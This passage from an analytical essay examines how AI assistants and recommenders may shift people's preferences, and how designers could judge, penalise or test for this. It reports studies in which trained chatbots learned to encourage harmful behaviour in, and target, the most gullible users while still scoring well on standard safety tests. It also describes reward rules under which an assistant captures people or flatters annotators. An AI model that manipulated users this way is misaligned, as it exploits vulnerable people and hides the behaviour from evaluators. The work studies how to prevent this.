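The method also assumes that Alice produced the state the robot finds. If an earlier assistant had already taken someone to PP, where they are in the programme and want to stay, RLSP would conclude that the person had chosen it. In the clinic version of the case, a flat full of empty bottles is evidence that the person wants to drink. Shah and colleagues mention that RLSP can also miss a preference. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

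The robot's inferences also depend on T, the assumed length of the history. When T was too short, the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted. When T was too long, it still learned what to leave alone but underestimated how much she wanted apples, because collecting only two in 100 steps suggests little interest in them. If a person's preferences change, T also determines which part of their life the robot uses as evidence.

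### Eight rules for choosing whose preferences count

A perfect record of someone's earlier preferences would still leave open whether those preferences should decide. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, using a model in which each preference state θ has its own reward function. Bob, who might become a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, who is too tired to want her trainer's nudges, have mathematically identical cases. Three further examples have different structures:

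- Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. The example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).
- A news feed can show clickbait, which readers like at first but which leaves them disillusioned with the feed.
- Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him anxious enough to aim for three or four, and he always drinks one less than his target.

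The table gives the best policy under each rule when Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired. The news results are for horizons of one or two steps.

| Rule | Whose preferences score each step | Bob and Diana | Derek | News feed | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's when the step begins | Influence | Leave alone | Clickbait on the last step | Leave alone |
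| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence | Poetry until the last step | News | Leave alone |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Poetry | Clickbait | Aim for three |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leave alone | Poetry | Clickbait | Aim for three |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
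| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Leave alone | Poetry | Clickbait until readers are disillusioned | Aim for four |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Aim for three or four |
| ParetoUD | Every preference state the person could reach must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Aim for three |

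(ParetoUD has a second condition, which rules out a policy if another acceptable one is better by some preferences and worse by none. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability.)

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Constrained real-time reward is the clearest case of excessive caution, because an agent following it does nothing in any of these examples, if showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree with them about which results are undesirable. For example, someone who thinks Derek should get his wish, however miserable it makes him, would rate initial reward more highly.

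### Real-time, initial and final reward

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him at every horizon above two steps, as calculated earlier. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, deterministic worlds with two preference states, where the person cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than is ever possible without the change, every optimal policy changes the person's preferences when the horizon is long enough.

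Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In one of their examples, the person initially gives a reward of 5 to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences them. After being influenced, they give 25 to doing nothing and 20 to influence, so both versions would rather the system did nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person on every step except the last earns 185.

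A defender of real-time reward could reply that the person's life goes better after the change. This requires the rewards before and after the change to be on a common scale, which a method that learns rewards from people's answers doesn't guarantee. The defender could also say that the natural Bob should have objected more strongly if he minded that much about the future. But then the influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

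Initial reward removes the benefit of winning Bob over. Its main fault is that it can lock in whatever the person happened to want first. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system influences him again, against his current wishes. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because by then its influence has kept him asking for conspiracy content.

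Judging by initial preferences could make a system obstructive. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which the player initially cares only about the score and about delivering plates of soup, but comes to enjoy any job they do. Putting an onion in a pot would raise the score, but it would also make the player enjoy working with onions. A robot that maximizes reward according to the player's initial preferences would block the player from doing it, because a player who enjoys that job will deliver fewer plates.

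Initial reward can also encourage a system to change the preferences it serves. Derek's ambition is best satisfied if he becomes a poet, so the assistant makes him one and keeps him writing. He rates every step of that life at −10. Changing his preferences isn't the assistant's goal, but it can't give him what he first wanted without changing them.

Final reward is intuitively appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But a system that can influence the person can also choose which preferences they will have when they look back. Under this rule, influencing Bob is optimal even if there is only one step. The assistant makes Derek write until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he spent writing.

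Carroll and colleagues liken the standard way of training language models on human feedback to final reward. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so the model can gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The researchers associate real-time reward with recommender systems that learn from clicks as people make them. Initial reward resembles learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations. A therapy chatbot trained this way would probably encourage any unhealthy thought patterns its user endorsed at the outset.

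### Capture and release

In the four-state case, suppose that someone who wants their old life gives 1 to each step that ends there, and someone who wants the programme gives 2 to each step that ends in it. All other steps are worth 0. The programme's value is higher because a pleasure programme is presumably better at pleasing the people who want it. The table gives totals over ten steps. When the assistant changes what the person wants, it does so on the first step and then waits for the person to move.

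| Starting state and policy | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO, leave the person alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OO, change the wish | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| PP, leave the person alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| PP, change the wish | 11 | 2 | 9 |

Real-time and final reward both encourage the assistant to draw the person into the programme and discourage it from getting them out. Under final reward, the assistant can do even better from OO, scoring 20, if it moves the person before changing their wish. The person ends up wanting the programme, so they also approve of the step on which the assistant took them there against their will.

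Both results come from the assumption that the programme is more pleasing. If every satisfied step were worth 1, real-time reward would be the same whether the agent left the person at home or changed their wish. With the original numbers, an agent following either rule brings an addicted person into the clinic and keeps them there. If the addicted person were easier to please than the recovering one, relapse would score higher under both rules.

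Under initial reward, the assistant leaves the person alone in both states. This prevents capture from OO, but it also prevents release from PP. A second assistant brought in to help the captured person would defend the capture if its record of their preferences began on the day it arrived. A designer could avoid this by using preferences recorded before the first assistant acted, but in the clinic version, the person might have been deep in addiction at that time.

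Like a starting-state baseline, the recorded preferences also cause problems when people change their own minds. If the friend's letter makes the person in OO want the programme, each step they then spend there is worth 0. An assistant that can restore the old wish therefore has a reason to do so. One that can't will carry the person home on every second step, and the person will walk back each time.

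The natural shifts reward would allow the letter, as the inaction baseline does. But the formula weights each preference state by its overall probability under inaction. In the earlier example, where one person in ten would come on their own to want the programme, the old wish therefore keeps nine-tenths of the weight, even for the people who have already given it up.

Initial reward, as set out here, doesn't protect the wish itself, because the reward function covers where the person is but not what they want to want. Starting in OO, an assistant could repeatedly make the person want the programme on one step and their old life on the next. The person would never leave home, so the assistant would score 10, the same as for doing nothing.

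In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended ones. Limited preferences rank situations on the assumption that the person's preferences stay as they are. Extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences, so they can include a wish not to become someone who loves the programme. Voorhoeve argues that a measure of welfare should use extended preferences, because commitment to a cause, a friend or an art includes wanting to keep caring about it. The natural Bob's −100 for being influenced partly captures such a wish by penalizing the act of influence, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about moving from one reward function to another.

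### Whether earlier or later preferences should decide

Extended preferences sharpen the disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves, because each self also evaluates the other. Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Paul the artist rates his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. If he became the banker, he would rate the banker's life 1.

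If each life is judged by the preferences Paul has while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. His present wish to remain someone who cares about art then has no effect on the result, and helping him lose his artistic values benefits him more than helping him keep them. Judging both lives by the artist's preferences reverses the result. But once Paul is a banker, turning him back into an artist counts as an improvement by this standard, even though he now thinks it would make his life worse.

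Averaging the two sets of preferences doesn't remove either problem. Suppose Paul was an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten, and each set of preferences is weighted by how long he held it. Evening classes in art appreciation would then count as good for him even if, as a banker, he saw no value in them.

Several philosophers have considered how someone should choose when the choice will change them. Carroll and colleagues relate initial reward to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which bases rational choice on a person's present aims and gives no special weight to future ones. Krister Bykvist holds that people should also consider how their possible future selves would evaluate the lives they would then have. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubts that such choices can be rational, because the decision changes the basis for judging it. Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted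 average of the different selves' utility functions.

Pettigrew's proposal gives a definite answer in the four-state case. If the old preferences have weight α and the new ones 1 − α, a step at home is worth α and a step in the programme is worth 2(1 − α), so home is better when α is above 2/3. An assistant with weights fixed in that range would leave the person alone in OO and release them from PP, which none of the three rules in the table achieves. In the clinic version, an assistant with the same weights would return a recovering person to addiction, so somebody has to choose the weights case by case.

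Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but have two doubts. If the person reassesses the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices could produce inconsistent plans. They also question whether the weights can be separated from the utility functions, because the natural Bob's preferences presumably already include how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later.

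A thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson makes the case for the earlier self more directly. Someone is devoted to their spouse, family and friends, to philosophy and to mountain biking. A pill would replace all these attachments with desires that are easier to satisfy, and would raise their lifetime well-being. Suppose somebody gives them the pill against their wishes. They end up contented, but there is a good argument that this wrongs them and leaves them worse off. Giving them the pill destroys attachments they actually had, while withholding it frustrates none of the desires that would have approved of it, because those desires never come to exist.

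This argument gives a reason not to capture the person in OO. It is less clear about release from PP, where the person now wants the programme and will want home again only if the assistant restores that wish. To justify the release, one has to claim that a wish can still have authority after the person has lost it. Voorhoeve finds this claim implausible when Paul has become a banker by ordinary means.

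One reason to judge by a person's later preferences is that the later self may know more. A child who refuses to learn to read is wrong about what reading will be like, and most adults can remember resisting something they came to value. A person can also be wrong to neglect preferences they will have anyway, and a good adviser can point this out. The wish for the programme is different if the person will have it only because the assistant creates it. Trying the programme could still teach them something, so their later preference has some force if they try it with their old values intact and then change their mind. It has much less force if the assistant changes what they want before they try it, as it does on the route through OP.

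Another reply is that two such different sets of preferences can't be compared. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for their sake. This reply avoids the conclusion that the pill is good for them, but it also removes any reason based on their welfare to stop them.

Voorhoeve accepts that some changes discredit the later view, such as those caused by coercion, an undermined ability to think, or an unduly limiting environment. This distinction is more useful to an evaluator than a general preference for earlier or later selves. The evaluator could reject a wish to stay in the programme if the assistant produced it by deception, without rejecting a wish for recovery that grew out of honest conversation. But the evaluator would need to know how each change came about, and the four states don't include that information.

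For changes that have no such fault, Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of things that people with very different values recognise as important, rather than by preference satisfaction. The list includes health, leisure, family and friends, and the conditions that let people keep or develop the values they want. By this standard, the programme could harm someone who loves it if it made them lose their health or their friends. The usual objection is that one list for everybody doesn't fully respect each person's view of their own good. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences can do that either, once people's views of which preferences to have can change.

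### Requiring both selves to agree

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between a person's earlier and later selves can require both to approve. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea to a debate about nudges, attempts to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterward that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing what people prefer, and suggested requiring their approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this requirement to longer sequences of actions and to every preference state the person could reach.

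The requirement works well when the selves agree on what is bad. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to pursue either. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but all the selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

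In the four-state case, the selves don't agree on anything. Changing the wish reduces the total from 10 to 1 by the old preferences when the person starts in OO, and from 20 to 2 by the new preferences when they start in PP. Only policies that keep the person where they are meet the requirement, so it blocks both capture and release. It therefore favours whichever self is already in place, and an evaluator can't use it to decide whether the person in PP ought to be there.

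ParetoUD has an advantage over reachability penalties because it gets stricter as an assistant gets more persuasive, whereas those penalties fall as an agent gets better at restoring old wishes. A more persuasive assistant can bring about more preference states, and each of them has a veto. But some of these vetoes are absurd. If someone asks for help moving to the seaside, and the assistant could in principle have made them dread the sea, that possible preference can block the move. Pettigrew's version avoids this by considering only the person's preferences before and after the change.

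Even requiring the actual selves to agree can permit manipulation that comes with a benefit. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the programme is worth −1 by the old preferences and 1 by the new ones, home is worth 0 by both, and relieving an illness, which the assistant can also do, is worth 3 by both.

| Policy | Value by the old preferences | Value by the new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
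| Relieve the illness | 3 | 3 |
| Relieve the illness and make the person want the programme | 2 | 4 |

Both selves prefer the last policy to inaction, so it passes Pettigrew's test. It also passes ParetoUD, because the new self prefers it to only relieving the illness. The evaluator could reject the policy by requiring both selves to rank a policy above every alternative, but then no policy would pass, because the old self would choose relief at home and the new self would choose relief in the programme.

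## Penalising induced preference change and removing the reward for it

A designer who can't settle whose preferences to judge the result by can still try to stop the agent from changing people's preferences more than they would have changed anyway. This requires an estimate of that natural drift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a designer might get one for a recommender system, the software that chooses what appears in a person's feed.

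A recommender trained to maximize engagement over a long period can increase engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Some tastes may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for them or because the people who have them click more predictably. The designer can't detect this shift from an ordinary engagement score, which would stay high even if the system completely overwrote someone's preferences, as long as the person kept clicking.

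### Learning how preferences change

At each step t, the recommender shows the user a slate, or list of items, and the user chooses one item, xₜ. A vector uₜ represents the user's preferences at that step. The item's value to the user is uₜᵀxₜ, which is larger when the item matches their preferences better. The recommender has a record of slates and choices but never observes uₜ.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to fill this gap. It takes a user's slates and choices so far and produces a probability distribution over their next preferences. A choice model, which the designer specifies in advance, uses this distribution to predict which item the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices in the historical data.

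The designer can then test a new recommender before any real user sees it. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender produces a slate, and the choice model simulates a click. The program adds that click to the user's history and repeats the process. Many such runs show where users' preferences would probably end up. Because the prediction starts from each user's own record, it can identify the people who were going to change their minds anyway better than a population average can.

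If an earlier recommender has already influenced users, a second network uses their later clicks to infer the preferences they probably started with. The designer can then simulate how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

The choice model is the most demanding assumption. If someone's clicks change, either their preferences have changed or they are acting on the same preferences differently, and the clicks alone don't show which. In the paper's tests, the network did almost as well with a somewhat wrong choice model as with the right one, but those tests used simulated users.

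### Penalising departures from safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few preference changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change, so the user keeps their initial preferences u₀. Another is natural drift, which would ideally be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the drift that would occur under a recommender that picks slates at random.

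Let r(u) be the value of the item the user actually chose, as judged by preferences u. The distance between the induced preferences and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[r(uₜ) − r(uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)]

D is large if the person now likes what they choose but wouldn't have liked it with the safe preferences. The penalised recommender maximizes, over all steps, the expected value of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜⁿᵃᵗ)

where uₜⁿᵃᵗ stands for the preferences under natural drift and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The experiments set both to 1. This is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance from the engagement score.

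Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near either of two other points, which made them more profitable. The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step histories and trained the network on 7,500 of them. The table gives average totals over ten steps for recommenders that trained on the true user dynamics. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next step.

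| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove almost everyone to the same small region of the circle, while natural drift would have taken them the other way. Users ended up with items that their earlier selves would, on balance, have slightly disliked. The short-sighted recommender had a weaker version of the same effect, so making a system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

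Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company might well notice it. The sums are also weaker evidence than they look, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximize exactly that sum. A high score shows that the training worked, but not whether the sum measures the right thing.

A real designer would have to rely on the learned network both to train the recommender and to check it. For a penalised recommender trained this way, the network estimated a natural-drift value of 4.41, close to the true value of 4.43. For the unpenalised one, it estimated 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The network still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its error was much larger for the one that manipulated people, probably because that recommender led users into histories unlike any in the training data.

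### The penalty in the four-state case

Suppose each step is worth 1 to someone who is where they want to be and 0 otherwise, but the programme is worth v to a person who wants it. Natural drift is whatever would happen if the assistant waited, and both weights are 1. Leaving the person at home in OO then scores 1 by each of the three standards, or 3 per step. Once the assistant has made them want the programme and they have moved in, each step scores v by their current preferences and 0 by the other two standards. Capturing the person therefore scores higher only if v is above 3, and the designer can raise that threshold by raising the weights.

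This score depends on what the person has come to want and where they are, not on how well the assistant could restore their old wishes. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, by contrast, both give a lower penalty to an agent that could undo the change. The assistant also keeps losing score for as long as the person stays there, so it can't accept a single loss and keep the benefit.

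The two safe shifts conflict in the case of the friend's letter, which makes the person want the programme without the assistant's help. If the assistant lets the letter arrive, each later step scores v by current preferences, 0 by initial preferences and v by natural drift, or 2v in total. If it hides the letter, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, or 2 in total. The totals are equal when v is 1, so the assistant has no reason to respect the person's change of mind, and it does better by hiding the letter when v is lower. A designer can prevent this by giving natural drift enough extra weight compared with the initial preferences.

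Using a random policy to represent natural drift would be a mistake here. An assistant that chose at random between moving the person, changing their wish and waiting would change the wish on a third of steps. After three steps, about 48% of people who had wanted their old life would want the programme, and the penalty would count this as natural drift. Random slates are a more reasonable choice for a feed, but they still depend on the platform's stock, so a random feed will be mostly clickbait if the stock is.

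The backwards estimate could help someone an earlier assistant has already taken to PP, because it might recover their old wish from a longer history. In the clinic version, however, it would recover the wish to stay addicted.

### Removing the reward for changing a preference

A penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by changing someone's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the gain instead. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. People's preferences are their leading example, because a recommender meant to cater to users' tastes can do well by making users more predictable instead. They want the agent to have no incentive to influence preferences at all, which avoids having to work out which preferences it should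 encourage.

Their method begins with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. This is a simple version for the pleasure programme:

```
action ---------------> place ------> reward
   |                      ^
   +----- X ----> wish ---+
```

The assistant's action and the person's wish both affect where the person is, and the reward depends only on that place. In a diagram with one decision, an incentive to control something can arise exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through that thing to the reward. One such chain runs through the wish, even though the reward function does not include the wish. The X marks the arrow that a path-specific objective cuts. If being in the programme could itself change what someone wants, the designer would also have to cut the arrow from place to wish.

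The cut exists only in the agent's calculations. The designer picks a default, such as waiting, and predicts how the person's wish would develop under it. The agent then evaluates each action as if it could affect everything except the wish, which develops as predicted. The designer can make the prediction by simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how wishes usually change, or assuming the current wish stays fixed.

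In a small example from the paper, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person would still be on the path after the push, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent doesn't try to keep the person's position constant, which is the main difference from a side-effect penalty.

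An assistant with this kind of objective has no reason to hide the friend's letter or undo its effect. But the agent in the example also takes the short path if it pushed the person in by accident. Similarly, an assistant that accidentally changed someone's wish would carry on with the changed wish and have no incentive to correct its mistake.

Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally identify them, because nobody can observe a person responding to an action while their preferences develop as though the action had never happened. A simulator can calculate these effects if its model of the person is good enough, so this method needs a user model much as the penalty does.

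### Changing a preference by accident

Removing the incentive to influence the delicate state makes an agent safe only if that state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not chosen to influence it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling.

Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows what happens without stability. It used an existing simulation of a content recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The designers treated interests as delicate but not loyalty, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it, and they had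 little effect on accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics more often.

The four-state case is unstable in a similar way. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for every step that ends in the programme. From OO, changing the person's wish is worth nothing under a path-specific objective, because the calculation assumes that the person still wants their old life and stays at home. So the assistant moves them, which leads to PO. If it then waits, the person leaves. But in this model the person does nothing while the assistant is acting on them, so trying to change their wish keeps them in the programme for another step and earns 1, even if the attempt is assumed to fail. The assistant therefore tries, and succeeds, which leads to PP.

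This is the same path the original assistant took. The person is just as captured, even though the new assistant had no incentive to change what they want and was only keeping them in conversation.

Suppose the assistant could also keep the person there by playing cards. A path-specific objective would score cards and persuasion equally, and even a tiny penalty on departures from natural drift would then make the agent prefer cards. The two methods therefore complement each other, because the penalty has very little to outweigh when the agent gains nothing by changing the wish.

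Neither method suits an agent whose job is to change what people believe or want, such as a tutor or therapist. Removing the incentive to influence people would leave the agent with no reason to do its job, and a penalty would lower its reward when it succeeded.

### A test with real users

Both methods rely on models of people, so an evaluator needs to check them against what people do. A controlled trial can do this without a model. The evaluator records what each participant wants, randomly assigns some of them to use the assistant, and later asks everyone again. The control group's answers give an estimate of how much preferences drift without the assistant.

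Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people who want their old life. Six months later, 300 of the assistant's users want the programme, compared with 120 in the control group. The assistant is then responsible for the difference of about 180 people. The trial doesn't show which 180 of the 300 changed their minds because of the assistant, so it can support a judgement about the assistant but not about any one user's change of mind.

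The evaluator should keep three further records for each person, and keep them separate:

- Whether they can go back. This means going back without the assistant's help. To separate ability from desire, the evaluator could pay a random selection of users to spend a week in their old life and see whether they manage it.
- Whether they do go back. The evaluator withdraws the assistant from some users at random, pays them nothing, and watches what they do over the following weeks.
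- Whether their earlier statements asked for the change. Before the trial starts, participants say what they want and which changes in themselves they would welcome or object to. Statements collected afterwards don't count, because the assistant may have shaped them.

| Example | Can go back | Does go back | Asked for it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programme with a locked door | No | No | No |
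| The pleasure programme | Yes | No | No |
| A clinic the person asked to enter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bob, once the system leaves him alone | Yes | Yes | No |

The third record distinguishes the pleasure programme from the clinic, at least when the person in the clinic asked for help. The four states alone aren't enough to do this. Because Bob recovers as soon as the influence stops, the evaluator should also measure people while they are still using the system.

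An average over all users can also hide the people who most need protection. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Some gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. When all users responded this way, the model began to encourage them within a few rounds of training, although it had behaved almost entirely well at first.

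When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from background hints that they were gullible or overdependent, and it treated everyone else properly. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

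The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But with real users too, an average can hide large changes in a few people. If an assistant shifts 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect the others, the average moves by only 1 point. An evaluator should therefore look at the spread of changes, and recruit enough isolated or suggestible people to measure them separately.

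### How long a change of attitude lasts

There is good evidence that conversational systems can change what people think, and some evidence about how long the change lasts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international tournaments and had done about eight hours of paid preparation. These debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

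The advantage seems to come from how much information the systems can produce. When the researchers limited one system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. This matters for stability because an assistant that gives long, detailed answers for some innocent reason might also change people's opinions.

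In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments re-rated their attitudes 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI had raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

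So most of the effect of a short conversation wears off, but a little remains. This is reassuring about single conversations, but much less so about an assistant that people talk to every evening. Hackenburg and colleagues say the practical consequences may depend on how often people converse with AI. An attitude that would fade by itself may persist if the system keeps renewing it, as with Bob's conspiracy theories. A trial of a daily assistant would have to last as long as people normally use one.

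### When people are right not to go back

An earlier experiment found a longer-lasting effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and in the experiment with follow-ups the researchers found no significant rebound after ten days or two months. In their original analysis, the effect remained even if they assumed everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their old belief.

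The paper has since needed correction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers told *Science* about inconsistencies in how they had applied their screening criteria. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say a reanalysis supports the findings. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,094 screened participants, compared with the 2,190 believers in the original paper. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, and the abstract still gives a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

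Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Someone who did give it up can go back, in the sense that the same websites and forums are still there, but two months later they haven't. They didn't ask anyone to change their mind, and the system had instructions to persuade them. The three records are the same for this person as for the person in the pleasure programme.

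Few people would call this harm. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the system's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. People convinced by good evidence normally don't want their old belief back. Well-founded persuasion removes the wish to return as reliably as manipulation does, so an evaluator can't treat unwillingness to return as a sign of harm. A designer who used a penalty on departures from natural drift as a verdict of harm would make the same mistake. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure only as a reason to investigate further.

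That investigation has to cover how the change came about, and the person's own impression is a poor guide to this. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The evaluator therefore needs transcripts and an independent fact-checker.

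An extra comparison group can help separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of how the system presents it. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a later study of 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about two recent attacks on political figures. One group talked to a chatbot, another read a fact sheet listing 15 cited pieces of information, and a control group talked to the AI about cats and dogs. If an assistant changes people's minds much more than a fact sheet with the same content, the evaluator has a reason to look closely at what else the assistant is doing. The explanation may be innocent, since a conversation, unlike a fact sheet, can answer a person's own objections.

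Fact-checking is less useful when the change concerns what someone wants. A person can come to prefer the programme without believing anything false about it, and an accurate description of its pleasures might be what persuades them. The evaluator could instead ask broader questions at the start of the trial. Many people who believe a conspiracy theory would presumably say that they want to know if the evidence is against it, which gives the debunking a kind of advance permission. But the person in OO might say, just as sincerely, that they want to be happy. Whether that permits an assistant to make them want the pleasure programme depends on what they meant by "happy", so the evaluator should ask about that too, before the assistant can suggest an answer.
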